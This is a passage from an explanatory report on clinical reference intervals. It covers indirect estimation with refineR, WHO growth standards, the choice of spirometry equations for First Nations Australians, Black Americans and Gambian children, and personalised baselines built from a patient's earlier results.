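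Loose screening lets ill people into the reference group, as it probably did in Kintampo, but very strict screening leaves a small group that may differ from everyone else in age, income or diet. Ammer and colleagues point out that direct studies often rely on "super-healthy" people such as blood donors.

Many laboratories check a borrowed range instead of recruiting people to build their own. Under the usual guideline, they test 20 healthy local people and accept the range if no more than two fall outside it. If three or four do, they can make a second attempt. A correct range passes this check 99% of the time. A range that covers only the middle 80% of healthy results, and so flags far too many people, still passes 29% of the time. A range so wide that it covers the middle 99.8% passes almost every time, so the check does not catch ranges that are wide enough to classify ill people as normal.

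### Finding the healthy results in routine data

The indirect method is cheaper, and its data come from the same patients, machines and sample handling as the clinic's future results. One example is refineR, a free program by Ammer and colleagues. It assumes that most of the results are healthy and that ill people's results are rare within some range of values.

The program draws a histogram of all the results and finds the main peak, the one with the largest area. It then tries many curves that might describe the healthy results. Each curve has a centre μ, a spread σ, a skewness setting λ and a share P, the fraction of all results that are healthy. λ comes from the Box–Cox transformation, y = (x^λ − 1)/λ, which can turn lopsided data into a symmetrical bell curve. With λ = 1 the shape stays the same, and as λ approaches 0 the formula becomes a logarithm.

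For each curve, refineR predicts how many results should fall in each bar of the histogram and compares this with the actual count. It uses only bars that are close to the prediction, with a stricter limit for bars that are too tall, because ill people's results can only add to a bar. The best-matching curve becomes the estimate of the healthy population, and its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles become the reference interval. In the simulated tests, refineR's limits were off by 2.8% on average, compared with 5.6% for the direct method with 120 people and 3.1% with 400.

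#### How much illness the method tolerates

Indirect methods usually tolerate about 20% ill results, and 30–40% in some cases, according to *Intact Parathyroid Hormone Reference Intervals* (Meyer, Müller and colleagues, 2026). Ammer and colleagues tested simulated data with up to 60% ill results. The estimates became less accurate as the share rose, although they often stayed usable if the ill people's results were well separated from the healthy ones. Where the two groups overlapped heavily, as mild anaemia overlaps with healthy haemoglobin, the estimates were already getting worse at 20%. Collecting more data from the same clinics would not help much, because the share of ill results affects the estimate more than the sample size does (*Age-specific Reference Intervals of Abbott Intact PTH*, 2024).

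The method fails when most people are ill because the program has no information about anyone's health and treats the largest peak as the healthy one. Suppose 40% of a town's adults are well, with an average haemoglobin of 130 g/L, and 60% are anaemic, with an average of 105. Each group has a standard deviation of 10. The largest peak is at 105, and a perfect fit to it gives a range of about 85 to 125. Under that range, 95% of the anaemic adults count as normal and about 70% of the healthy ones count as high.

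Laboratories can remove some ill people before fitting the curve. Meyer and colleagues tried this with four years of parathyroid hormone results from a hospital in Stavanger, Norway. This hormone controls calcium in the blood. Keeping only patients who had a single result in that period lowered the upper limit the most, but left only a quarter of the data. After that step, excluding either intensive-care and cancer wards or patients with other abnormal tests changed the limits little.

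The same filter would probably work less well in a remote clinic. Staff there repeat tests for the many adults with diabetes or kidney disease, so the filter would leave few patients, and some of those may have only one result because they rarely reach the clinic. refineR also becomes less reliable below about 1,000 results.

An indirect range can flag fewer people and still be wrong. *Calculation of reference intervals using an indirect approach from laboratory database*, published in 2026, describes new ranges that cut the share of women flagged for ferritin, a measure of stored iron, from 38% to 13%. Its authors count the difference as fewer false positives, though they acknowledge that few of the people given this test were healthy. Flags would also fall if many of the women lacked iron and their low results had lowered the bottom of the new range.

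### How children grow and how they should grow

Child growth shows what an external health standard adds. A growth reference describes the heights and weights of a particular group of children at a particular time, whatever their health, while a growth standard describes how children grow in good conditions. For WHO's 2006 standards, researchers measured children in Brazil, Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States whose family circumstances favoured healthy growth and whose mothers breastfed and did not smoke. Young children in the six countries had similar average heights, which is the main argument for using one standard everywhere. Some countries still use their own charts because they think their healthy children grow differently.

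A child is stunted if their height is more than two standard deviations below the growth standard's average for their age and sex. If the children in one community are on average 1.5 standard deviations below this, with the usual spread, about 31% of them are stunted. A chart drawn from the same children would put its cut-off two standard deviations below their own average and flag about 2%, even if repeated infections and poor food had slowed the growth of most of them.

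A nurse with a full waiting room can still use the local chart to identify children who are growing much worse than their neighbours and decide whom to see first. But a health service cannot use it to work out how many children need better food or housing. Software that works from a local chart should therefore also show each child's position on the WHO standard.

Lung function has no equivalent standard. Its prediction equations come mostly from non-smokers without known lung disease, who were not selected for having grown up with clean air, good food and few chest infections.

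### Lung function in First Nations Australians

Spirometry is the usual test of lung function. The patient breathes in fully, then blows into a machine as hard and as long as possible. The machine measures the total volume blown out, called forced vital capacity or FVC, and the volume blown out in the first second, called FEV1. A low ratio of FEV1 to FVC points to narrowed airways, as in asthma. If the volumes are low but the ratio is normal, the patient's lungs may be small, stiff or scarred, or the predicted volumes may be too high for that patient. Most of the dispute about lung ranges concerns this pattern.

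An equation predicts the healthy value from the patient's age, sex and height, and software converts the difference between the measured and predicted values into a z-score. Doctors worry only about low values, so the usual limit is a z-score of −1.64, and 5% of healthy people fall below it. The most widely used equations come from the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI). The 2012 version has separate equations for "Caucasian", African American, North East Asian and South East Asian people, and a fifth, called "other/mixed", that averages the four. According to *Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012 Spirometry*, 77% of the 74,187 people behind these equations were in the "Caucasian" group and 5% were in the African American group. Australian guidance recommends the other/mixed equation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people.

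#### Earlier studies

Blake, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Spirometry reference values in Indigenous Australians*, searched for studies that compared healthy Aboriginal people's lung function with that of people of European ancestry. They found nine, all from rural or remote places, and none mentioned Torres Strait Islander participants. All nine reported lower values for Aboriginal people, some by as much as 30%. But none excluded smokers. Only two excluded people with known chest symptoms or illness, and only one of those two confirmed this from medical records. The GLI asks for at least 300 properly screened people to validate an equation, and only two of the studies tested that many people, screened or not.

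Five of the studies turned their results into equations. For the same hypothetical child, one equation predicted volumes up to 500 mL larger than the others did, so a child could be classed as healthy by one equation and ill by another. Blake and colleagues suspected that a strictly chosen sample would have values close to those of Europeans. In an earlier study by members of their group, Indigenous children with asthma averaged 95% of the European prediction for FEV1 and 100% for FVC, which would be surprising if healthy Indigenous children were at 70%.

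*Lung function parameters among Australian Aboriginal "Apparently Healthy" Adults* (2020), from the Northern Territory, also has a weak selection method. Of 1,350 tests on Aboriginal adults, the researchers kept 153 from people with normal chest imaging, and adjusted for smoking statistically instead of excluding smokers. Lung volumes were 20% lower than in non-Indigenous adults, and none of the 2012 GLI equations fitted. A chest image can look normal in someone with asthma or early damage from smoking, so this sample probably included people with lung disease.

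White, James and colleagues (2019), in *Selection of appropriate spirometry reference values in Aboriginal Australians*, screened more carefully. Their 87 participants, aged 5 to 76, had no history of lung disease or smoking. The researchers decided in advance that an equation would fit if the average z-score was within 0.5 of zero. With the "Other" equation, the averages were −1.49 for FEV1 and −1.62 for FVC, so using it would classify nearly half of these people as abnormal. The equation fitted the FEV1/FVC ratio almost exactly, with an average z-score of −0.01. They therefore supported using the ratio to detect blocked airways and called for new equations for the volumes.

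#### The 2024 study

Collaro, Foong and colleagues (2024), in *Which reference equation should we use for interpreting spirometry values*, came to a different conclusion from a much larger sample. They combined three studies from Queensland, the Northern Territory and Western Australia, carried out between 2015 and 2022, in which 2,700 First Nations people produced a usable FEV1. They counted a person as healthy only if all of the following were true:

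- no doctor had confirmed a lung disease, according to the questionnaire or medical records
- the person had had no wheeze or difficulty breathing in the past twelve months
- the person had smoked fewer than 100 cigarettes in their life
- anyone aged 30 or over had a body mass index of 30 or less, because obesity reduces lung volumes.

This left 1,467 people, 78% of the children and 30% of the adults. Collaro and colleagues judged an equation to fit well if the average z-score was within 0.5 of zero, the standard deviation was about 1, and about 90% of people were within 1.64 of the average. The shares below the limit in the table are estimates that assume a bell curve with the measured average and spread.

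| GLI equation | Healthy: average z, FEV1 / FVC | Healthy below FEV1 limit | Not healthy: average z, FEV1 / FVC | Not healthy below FEV1 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 "Caucasian" | −0.64 / −0.63 | 15% | −1.40 / −1.34 | 42% |
| 2012 other/mixed | −0.08 / 0.02 | 6% | −0.94 / −0.83 | 29% |
| 2022 global | −0.27 / −0.21 | 6% | −0.80 / −0.65 | 21% |

The 2022 global equation is race-neutral and uses only age, sex and height. It and the other/mixed equation both fitted the healthy group well. The other/mixed equation came closer to zero overall, but it overestimated how fast lung function falls with age and how much it rises with height. Collaro and colleagues recommended the global equation and accepted other/mixed as an alternative.

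Healthy participants' lung volumes were about 9% lower than the "Caucasian" equation predicts, while those of the excluded people were 18–20% lower. Earlier studies had reported reductions close to 18–20% as normal for Aboriginal people, so the older ranges probably included data from many people who smoked or had lung disease.

If a laboratory had built its range from all 2,700 people, without excluding those classed as not healthy, the lower limit for FEV1 would have been at a z-score of about −2.2 on the global equation. Only about 10% of the group classed as not healthy would have fallen below it, half as many as with the usual limit. An AI system that used this range would have flagged fewer people and seemed better adapted to the community.

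#### What remains uncertain

Healthy people tested in rural and remote places had lower lung volumes than those tested in cities, by 0.34 standard deviations for FEV1 and 0.45 for FVC after adjustment for age, sex and height. The gap widened with age. The urban group's average z-scores on the global equation were almost exactly zero. Collaro and colleagues took the gap as a sign that social and environmental conditions affect lung function. If they are right, a range built only from healthy remote residents would count the effects of smoke, infection or poor housing as normal. But they classified people by where they were tested, not where they lived. The groups also differed in background, since 86% of the urban group were Aboriginal people without Torres Strait Islander background, compared with 40% of the rural and remote group.

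The sample is weakest for the people most likely to have lung disease. The median age of the healthy group was 12, only 405 were adults, and the equations fitted FEV1 and FVC less well at older ages. Volunteers came forward at schools, community stalls and sporting events, and young athletes may have better lungs than their neighbours. Conversely, people with lung damage from a childhood infection could have passed the screening if it was undiagnosed and had caused no recent symptoms.

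The disagreement with White and colleagues is also hard to explain fully. Their other/mixed averages were about 1.5 standard deviations lower, although they too excluded smokers and people with lung disease. They tested only 87 people, and Collaro and colleagues also screened for recent symptoms and obesity, but these differences may not account for so large a gap. A clinic in a community that neither study visited should test some carefully screened local people before relying on either result.

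### Removing race from the equations in the United States

American laboratories have long predicted smaller lung volumes for Black patients than for White patients of the same age, sex and height, because studies found that Black Americans had volumes 12–15% lower. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* (2025) repeats this figure. If undetected lung damage was more common among the Black participants in those studies than among the White ones, the adjustment hides disease. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended using one global equation for everyone. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that "race-neutral" describes how clinics choose the equation, not the equation itself, which is a weighted average of the race-specific ones.

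In 2024, researchers used data on 369,077 people from American health surveys, a heart study, the transplant register and the UK Biobank to project the effect of the switch. In the United States, the switch would change whether 12.5 million people count as having impaired breathing. The number of people with low volumes but a normal ratio would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. Annual disability payments would rise by about $1.1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans. About 754,000 Black adults who work with dust or fumes could fail the lung standard for firefighters. On the 2020 waiting list for lung transplants, Asian and Black candidates would have moved up 21 places on average and waited about four days less.

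Switching from race-based to race-neutral equations hardly changed how well lung function predicted symptoms, hospital admissions, new lung disease or death. The researchers measured prediction with the C statistic, the chance that a person who later has the event had a lower z-score than a person who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The differences in C statistic between the two kinds of equation ranged from −0.008 to 0.011.

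These results are compatible because the C statistic averages over every possible cut-off, while a diagnosis or a disability payment depends on one. At the usual limit of −1.64, the race-neutral equation flagged more of the Black participants who had lung problems and more of those who did not. Among White and Hispanic participants, it flagged fewer of both. The same trade-off arises in treatment. Surgeons in another study were less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer from a Black patient when they saw race-neutral results, which could prevent complications or deny someone a cure.

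An AI model that uses the measured volumes, age, sex and height can rank patients by risk without any of these equations, but the results of a model that relies on the "abnormal" flag depend on which equation the laboratory chose.

#### Effects in Atlanta and Boston

Russell, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, applied the new equations to tests from 7,877 patients at Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta, 89% of them Black. The share of patients with an abnormal FEV1 rose from 37.4% to 52.1% among Black patients and fell from 48.0% to 38.0% among White patients. After the change, nearly 75% of all tests had at least one abnormal result. The study does not show whether the new categories detect disease better.

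Total lung capacity, the volume of air in fully inflated lungs, changed much more. The share of Black patients with an abnormal result rose from 6.7% to 40.8%. The hospital's old equation for men dated from 1964 and was based on "healthy" people, many of whom smoked. The laboratory also lowered the predicted value by 12% for Black patients. Both practices hid disease. GLI's replacement equations can instead flag healthy people, because they are based only on White people. Replacing a lax range with one from an unrepresentative group can therefore reduce missed illness but add false alarms, and we cannot tell from the new flag rate how common either error is.

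Follow-up can help tell them apart, as in the harm check. In *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, Vyas, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined the records of 24,662 patients at a Boston hospital who had repeated lung tests between 1997 and 2020. The race-neutral equation changed the FEV1 classification of 110 of the 988 Black patients from normal to abnormal. These patients lost 2.06% of their starting FEV1 a year, compared with 1.59% for Black patients who were normal by both equations and 1.89% for those who were abnormal by both.

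The reclassified patients therefore looked more like the ill group, as expected if the race-neutral equation had found real disease. But the differences were not statistically significant, and the true value behind the 2.06% estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64% to 3.47%. FVC declined no faster in the reclassified Black patients than in those with normal results. Vyas and colleagues had no data on deaths, so the sickest patients may have dropped out of the comparison.

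### Healthy children in the Gambia

A race-neutral equation does not suit everyone even after researchers screen out illness, though the Australian and American results might suggest it does. *Impact of race-neutral global reference equations on spirometry interpretation in healthy children* (Nkereuwem, Edem and colleagues, 2024) shows this with usable tests from 86 children and teenagers aged 5 to 18 in the Western Region of the Gambia. None smoked, had a known chronic lung condition or had recently had a chest infection.

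| GLI equation | Average z-score, FEV1 | Average z-score, FVC | Called abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 African American | −0.91 | −0.97 | 27% |
| 2012 South East Asian | −1.33 | −1.23 | about 34% |
| 2022 global | −1.62 | −1.66 | about 53% |

The North East Asian equation did worst, classifying 83% of the children as abnormal. Even the best-fitting equation flagged more than five times the 5% expected from a single test, although "abnormal" here combined several measures, which raises the expected share somewhat.

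With the global equation, the standard deviation for FEV1 was 0.75, narrower than expected, so the low average reflects low values in almost the whole group rather than in a few sick children. Inherited differences could cause such a shift, and so could something that affected nearly all the children, such as poor nutrition or smoky air. Nearly a third of them lived with tobacco smoke, and the study had no measurements that could separate these causes. The sample is also small, and the children were originally the comparison group in a tuberculosis study.

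Body proportions are one cause that researchers could measure. Lungs sit in the trunk, but the equations use standing height, so their predictions are too high for people with long legs and a short trunk. Collaro and colleagues had earlier found that sitting height makes up a smaller part of standing height in First Nations children than in a large American survey. An equation using sitting height could adjust for each child's proportions, as a blood test does for Duffy-null neutrophil counts, without using ethnicity as a stand-in. It would still need testing against children's later health.

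### Race-neutral, group-specific and local equations

Supporters of race-neutral equations argue that race is a poor guide to a person's genes and that "healthy" samples carry the effects of poverty and pollution. Low lung function also predicts death about equally well in every racial group, according to research that Vyas and colleagues cite. On this view, predicting lower lung function for Black patients treats a risk as a harmless trait. The Australian results support the argument, because most of the supposed racial difference disappeared when researchers excluded smokers and people with symptoms.

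The argument for group-specific equations is that they fit each group better. Nkereuwem and colleagues cite a London study in which the race-specific GLI equations described lung function as normal in healthy children from several ethnic groups. Those children lived in the same city, which makes a purely environmental explanation less likely, although families in one city can live in very different conditions. Wallbanks also objects, in the early 2026 letter *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic*, that combining groups widens the range. With the 2012 equations, the upper and lower limits were already as much as two litres apart at some ages, and the race-neutral equation widens the gap. Results for some people in the "Caucasian" group could rise by up to 15 percentage points of the predicted value, which might hide early disease. The narrow spread of z-scores in the Gambia and Australia under the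 global equation is consistent with a wider range.

Cooper and Stanojevic (2026), in *Author Reply*, accepted that the limitations of every reference equation affect clinical decisions. They called for a review of decisions that depend on a single threshold and for better studies in more populations. In practice, patients just below and just above the threshold would receive similar care unless something else distinguished them.

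Other researchers build equations for their own region. *The Development of Population-Specific Spirometric Reference Equations for Iraqi Adults* (2025) gives the lack of Arab data in GLI as its reason. For *Spirometric reference equations and lung function testing in adults from Southwestern Tanzania* (2024), Wenzel, Siyame and colleagues tested 343 non-smoking adults in the Mbeya and Songwe regions without symptoms or a history of chronic lung disease. Their equation for men's FVC in litres is −4.553 − 0.011 × age + 0.053 × height in centimetres, which predicts about 4.1 litres for a 30-year-old man who is 170 cm tall.

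| Equation | Tanzanian adults called abnormal, of 343 |
|---|---|
| GLI 2012 | 72 (21%) |
| GLI 2022 global | 47 (14%) |
| New local equations, 2024 | 33 (10%) |
| Earlier Tanzanian equations, 2011 | 23 (7%) |

The new equations would flag about 10% of participants even if many of them had damaged lungs, so the low figure is not evidence that the equations are right. Each measure should flag about 5% of the people whose results produced the equation, and Wenzel and colleagues counted anyone with a low FVC or a low ratio. They acknowledge that many participants may have had damaged lungs and mention air pollution and earlier infections as likely causes. They also included people with obesity, which lowers lung volumes and affected 27% of the women. The two Tanzanian sets of equations differ by about half a standard deviation, so choosing local equations does not settle which range to use,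 even within one country.

For First Nations Australians, the evidence favours the global equation over a range built from remote clinic data, with the other/mixed equation as a reasonable comparison. Every available equation flags too many Gambian children, so a local equation is worth building from strictly screened children, provided that researchers follow them to see whether those with low volumes become ill. Until then, the ratio of FEV1 to FVC is the safest measure for automated flags in both places, because it varies much less between equations. The ratio can miss small or scarred lungs, so a clinician still has to judge a low volume from symptoms, history and later tests.

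Changing the equation can also create a false decline. If software tracks lung function as a percentage of the predicted value, a Black patient's percentage in Atlanta drops on the day the laboratory adopts the global equation, although the patient's lungs have not changed. Russell and colleagues' laboratory added a note about the new ranges to its reports, which helps a doctor but not a program that reads only the number. The program needs the measured volumes in litres and a record of which equation produced each percentage.

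## Using a patient's own past results as the baseline

Even a good local range describes a group, but once a patient has several earlier results on file, a clinic can check whether a new result is unusual for that person. This helps most where the group range fits badly, because a healthy patient whose usual level lies outside the range no longer triggers an alert at every visit.

### Variation within and between people

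Each person's results fluctuate around a setpoint, and setpoints differ from one person to the next. Laboratories express both kinds of variation as a percentage of the average. Creatinine is a waste product that muscles make and kidneys clear from the blood. The EFLM Biological Variation Database's *Meta Analysis for Creatinine*, a European pooling of published studies, puts its within-person variation at 4.4% and its between-person variation at 15.6%.

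The index of individuality is the first figure divided by the second, here 0.28. Eugene Harris introduced it in 1974 and included the laboratory's measurement error: √(within² + laboratory²) / between. Røys, Viste and colleagues (2025), in *A Parametric Empirical Bayes Approach to Personalized Reference Intervals*, report a long-term laboratory variation of 3.0% for creatinine at their hospital in Bergen, Norway, which raises the index to 0.34.

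A low index means that one healthy person's results occupy only a small part of the population range. Suppose healthy adults average 75 µmol/L. With the variation figures above, the middle 95% of single results runs from about 51 to 99. A woman whose setpoint is 60 would have to rise by 65% before being flagged, and by then her kidneys would be filtering about 40% less blood. A man whose setpoint is 95 would get a "high" result about one time in five while healthy. Repeating his test would not help much, because the second result will also be close to 95.

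When the index is high, each person's results vary across most of the population range, so little is lost by using that range without considering the patient's own usual results. Røys and colleagues measured variation within and between people in 30 healthy volunteers, who gave blood weekly for ten weeks. The hormone figures are for men only.

| Test | Within-person variation | Between-person variation | Index (without laboratory variation) |
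|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 4.4% | 16.0% | 0.28 |
| Albumin | 2.3% | 6.0% | 0.38 |
| Phosphate | 9.5% | 13.6% | 0.70 |
| 17-hydroxyprogesterone | 23.0% | 24.9% | 0.92 |
| Cortisol | 15.1% | 11.7% | 1.29 |
| 11-deoxycortisol | 50.0% | 33.5% | 1.49 |

By convention, a population range is a poor guide when the index of individuality is below 0.6 and a good one when it is above 1.4. The Croatian national recommendations for laboratories, *Post-analytical laboratory work*, follow this convention, but *The index of individuality is often a misinterpreted quantity characteristic* (1999) disputes the usual interpretation of the index. One reason for caution is that, on a first visit, a correct population range flags 5% of healthy people whatever the index. The index matters only on repeat visits, when a low value means that the same healthy people are flagged each time.

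### How long setpoints last

A personal baseline is useful only if a patient's setpoints are stable. The best evidence on this comes from Foy, Petherbridge and colleagues (2025), in *Haematological setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype*, who studied the complete blood count, a routine panel that covers red cells, white cells and platelets. According to Aarsand (2025), in *Utilizing the stability of individual homeostatic setpoints over time*, the main group was more than 12,000 adult outpatients with at least five isolated blood counts over 20 years. None had spent more than 48 hours in hospital at a time, and all were alive at the end.

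To find each patient's setpoint, the researchers fitted up to three bell curves to the patient's results and took the centre of the largest, so that a few results from an illness would not skew the estimate. An earlier preprint, *Hematologic setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype* (2023), defines an isolated count as an outpatient test more than 30 days from any other blood test. In the preprint, variation within a person over 20 years was only 30–70% as large as variation between people. One patient's white-cell count stayed between 4.5 and 8.1 for most of that time, while the hospital's reference range was 4.5 to 11.0.

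Foy and colleagues found that a typical healthy adult's nine setpoints, taken together, differ from those of 98% of other healthy adults, and that the differences last at least 20 years. If the nine measures were independent, a patient's range for each one could include 65% of other patients, and only 2% would fall within all nine ranges. A single measure such as haemoglobin therefore distinguishes people much less well than all nine together.

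Setpoints also predicted illness. Among apparently healthy adults, the absolute risk of several conditions, including heart attack and stroke, diabetes and kidney disease, varied by more than two percentage points depending on the setpoint, and the risk of dying within ten years varied by more than five. Foy and colleagues also looked back over old records and found that using setpoints improved sensitivity and specificity in evaluating diabetes, kidney disease, iron deficiency, thyroid problems and some blood cancers.

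Departures from the setpoint were also associated with later death. In the preprint, Foy and colleagues compared white-cell setpoints from 2002–2006 with each patient's worst outpatient value in 2007. One-year mortality was highest, at 6.9%, in patients with a high setpoint and a low current count, compared with 4.5% in those with a low setpoint and a high current count. For nearly every measure, a result outside the patient's own range was a stronger sign of later death than a result outside the hospital's range.

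These findings support using a personal baseline, but a patient's stable setpoint can still be unhealthy. The setpoints associated with higher mortality were often well inside the normal range and had been there for years. In the preprint, ten-year mortality was 14.6% among patients whose red cells had a haemoglobin concentration of 33.5–34.5 and 10.5% among those at 34.5–35.5, although the two groups were almost the same age.

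The main group also excluded anyone who had died or had a long hospital stay in 20 years, so few adults over 50 might qualify in a remote community with a lot of kidney disease and serious infection. Setpoints shifted after menopause, pregnancy, liver disease, an underactive thyroid and removal of the spleen, although ageing alone changed most measures by less than 1% per decade. Close relatives had similar setpoints and couples did not, which suggests inheritance, but the genetic analysis covered only people of European ancestry because the biobank had too few others.

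### A range built from one person's results

The simplest way to turn past results into a range is a model by Coşkun, Aarsand and colleagues, which needs only the patient's earlier results and published figures for variation. For example, a patient might have creatinine results of 68, 70 and 72 µmol/L from times when they were well.

1. Average the results. This gives 70, the estimate of the setpoint.
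2. Combine the within-person and laboratory variation: √(4.4² + 3.0²) = 5.3%.
3. Multiply by 1.96 to cover 95% of future results: 10.4%.
4. Widen the margin for the small number of results by multiplying by √(1 + 1/n), where n is the number of results. For three results the factor is 1.15, and the margin becomes 12.1%.
5. Apply the margin to the average: 70 ± 8.4, or about 62 to 78.

In the step 4 factor, the 1 accounts for the ordinary fluctuation of the next result, and the 1/n accounts for the uncertainty in the average, which shrinks as results accumulate. The margin is 14.8% with one earlier result, 12.1% with three and 10.9% with ten. It can never go below 10.4%, so most of the narrowing comes from the first few results, and the model's designers recommend at least three.

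If the patient's next result is 90, only the personal range flags it, because 90 is within the population range of 51 to 99. The result is 29% above the patient's average, which for creatinine corresponds to the kidneys filtering roughly a fifth less. A doctor would want to know that, even if the cause turned out to be a new medicine or dehydration.

The model assumes that everyone's creatinine fluctuates by the same percentage, and that percentage is uncertain. The EFLM Biological Variation Database gives a confidence interval of 2.4% to 4.9% for within-person variation, which would put the margin in this example between 8.7% and 13.0%. The underlying studies are mixed in quality. *Critical appraisal and meta-analysis of biological variation estimates for kidney related analytes* graded 61 papers on creatinine and six other kidney tests, and gave 48 of them a C and only three an A.

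A second version of the Coşkun model uses the patient's own variation instead of a published figure. This suits patients whose results fluctuate unusually much or little, but it typically needs at least five results. Five results still give an imprecise estimate of spread, so the multiplier in step 3 has to rise from 1.96 to about 2.78.

Personal ranges are usually narrower than population ranges, but Aarsand describes a 2023 study in which about half the participants had a personal range wider than the population range for a few of the measures. An alert system that switched to personal ranges would therefore flag some people less often and others more often. Sometimes it would flag the same patient less often on one test and more often on another.

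### Comparing only two results

Hospital laboratories already use a simpler tool, the reference change value, which is the smallest difference between two consecutive results that ordinary fluctuation is unlikely to explain. *Post-analytical laboratory work* gives the formula as 1.96 × √2 × √(within² + laboratory²), which comes to 14.8% for creatinine. This is the Coşkun margin with one earlier result, since √(1 + 1/1) = √2. According to the Croatian recommendations, a difference beyond the limit can also mean a problem with the sample, such as a swapped tube, so the check is useful even when the patient's health has not changed.

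*Prediction interval* gives an example with invented data. A patient's glucose rises from 4.22 to 5.11 mmol/L overnight. Both values are within the population range of 3.88 to 5.55, but the rise is larger than the patient's usual fluctuation.

The weakness of the reference change value is that it compares each result only with the previous one. Suppose a patient's creatinine reads 70, 78, 86 and 95 at successive annual checks. Each rise is between 10% and 12%, so none exceeds the limit of 14.8%, yet the total rise is 36%. The personal range of 62 to 78 from the example above would flag the third result. Røys and colleagues see an advantage in using only the last result when a setpoint drifts harmlessly, because the baseline moves with the patient. This is a disadvantage for creatinine in a community with a lot of kidney disease, where a slow drift is just what the clinic hopes to catch.

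The reference change value and the Coşkun range also don't correct for regression to the mean. A patient whose first cortisol result is very high probably has a fairly high setpoint and was also above it that day. The next result will tend to be closer to the average even if nothing has changed.

### Shrinking the personal average towards the group

Røys and colleagues use parametric empirical Bayes, a method McIntosh and Urban published in 2003 for cancer screening. The baseline starts at the group's average and moves towards the patient's own average as results come in.

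Before any test, the best guess at a patient's setpoint is the group's average, and a typical error in that guess is the between-person standard deviation, σ_between. After n results, the patient's own average is another guess, with a typical error of σ_within/√n. Here σ_within includes the laboratory's error. The standard way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by one over its squared error. The patient's average therefore has a weight of n/σ²_within and the group's average has a weight of 1/σ²_between. The patient's share of the total weight is

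B = (n/σ²_within) / (n/σ²_within + 1/σ²_between) = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within/n).

The estimated setpoint is the group's average plus B times the gap between the patient's average and the group's. As B rises from 0 to 1, the estimate moves from the group's average to the patient's own. Dividing through by σ²_between gives B = 1/(1 + I²/n), where I is the index of individuality, so tests with a low index need very little shrinkage.

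The margin for the next result is 1.96 × √(σ²_within + (1 − B) × σ²_between). The first term is the patient's ordinary fluctuation, and the second is the remaining uncertainty about their setpoint. With no earlier results, B is 0 and the margin is that of the ordinary population range. As results accumulate, B approaches 1 and the margin narrows until it reflects only the patient's own fluctuation.

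For creatinine with a group average of 75 µmol/L, the standard deviation is 11.7 µmol/L between people (σ_between) and 4.0 µmol/L within one person (σ_within). The table is for the man whose results average 95 µmol/L.

| Earlier results | B | Estimated setpoint | Expected range for the next result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75 | 51–99 |
| One, at 95 | 0.90 | 92.9 | 82–104 |
| Five, averaging 95 | 0.98 | 94.5 | 86–103 |

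After a single result, the man is no longer flagged for a reading of 101, and a drop to 80 would count as a change even though 80 is close to the group's average. The calculation assumes that results fluctuate by the same number of units at every level. In practice they fluctuate more at higher levels, so Røys and colleagues first transform the results, using logarithms or the Box–Cox formula that refineR uses.

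Shrinkage hardly alters the creatinine estimate, but it matters for noisy tests. With the Bergen figures for men's cortisol, B, the weight on the patient's own results, is 0.36 after one result and 0.73 after five. A man whose first result is 20% above average therefore gets an estimated setpoint 7% above average. The margin for his next result is about 36% of the average, compared with 44% for the reference change value, because it is centred on the estimated setpoint rather than the first result.

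### Tests on healthy volunteers in Norway

The method needs a group average, a total spread and a value of B. Røys and colleagues obtained these in two ways, from the controlled study of 30 volunteers and from the Bergen laboratory's routine records from 2015 to 2023. In the records, they ran refineR on patients' first results to estimate the average and spread of the healthy majority, then discarded results outside the central 99% of that distribution. To find B, they plotted pairs of consecutive results from the same patients and measured the slope. For albumin, the slope over 930,184 pairs was 0.66, so a patient who was ten units above average on one test was typically 6.6 units above it on the next.

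They then applied the ranges to the volunteers' weekly results. Since everyone was healthy, a well-calibrated 95% range should flag about 5%.

| Test | Routine records: population range | Routine records: personal range | Volunteer study: population range | Volunteer study: personal range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albumin | 4.7% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Creatinine | 0.7% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| Phosphate | 5.4% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
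| Cortisol (men) | 3.9% | 3.1% | 11.7% | 16.4% |
| 17-hydroxyprogesterone (men) | 0.0% | 5.5% | 17.3% | 9.4% |

Personal ranges cut albumin flags from 4.7% to 0.3% and raised 17-hydroxyprogesterone flags from 0% to 5.5%, against a target of 5%. The result for 17-hydroxyprogesterone, a hormone that the adrenal glands make on the way to cortisol, was therefore almost on target. The personal albumin ranges were narrower than the population range, but each was centred on the volunteer's own level, so almost no results fell outside them. A rate so far below 5% means that they were still wider than these volunteers' own fluctuation required, which would make them slow to flag a patient whose albumin is falling. With variation figures from the volunteer study, both tests miss the 5% target in the opposite direction.

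Røys and colleagues suspect that the routine records contain more variation than the controlled study did, from sources such as sample handling and time of day. This variation, like illness between two tests, would lower the slope and widen the range. They used a regression that gives outlying pairs less weight, and they advise against using data in which more than 30% of results come from ill people. For albumin in a community with widespread kidney disease or infection, that share could easily be higher, which would make the personal ranges too wide for everyone.

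The figures from the volunteer study look better calibrated on the whole, but Røys and colleagues tested them on the same people who had supplied them. They also fail badly for cortisol. To get a single within-person figure, the researchers had to leave out seven men whose cortisol variation differed too much from the others'. The resulting range flagged 16.4% of results when they tested it on all the men. People whose results fluctuate more than average would keep getting false alarms under this method, however long their records.

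None of the volunteers was ill, so the study can measure false alarms but not whether personal ranges catch disease earlier. Studies of cancer markers have found that the same method detected cancer earlier. For ordinary blood tests, *Personalized reference intervals by parametric empirical Bayes* (Martínez-Espartosa, Varo and González, 2026) calls for trials that measure patients' outcomes and for validation in each clinical setting. Aarsand, who helped develop the Coşkun model, also says there is still a lack of evidence that personal ranges improve outcomes.

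### What a clinic needs before it can use personal ranges

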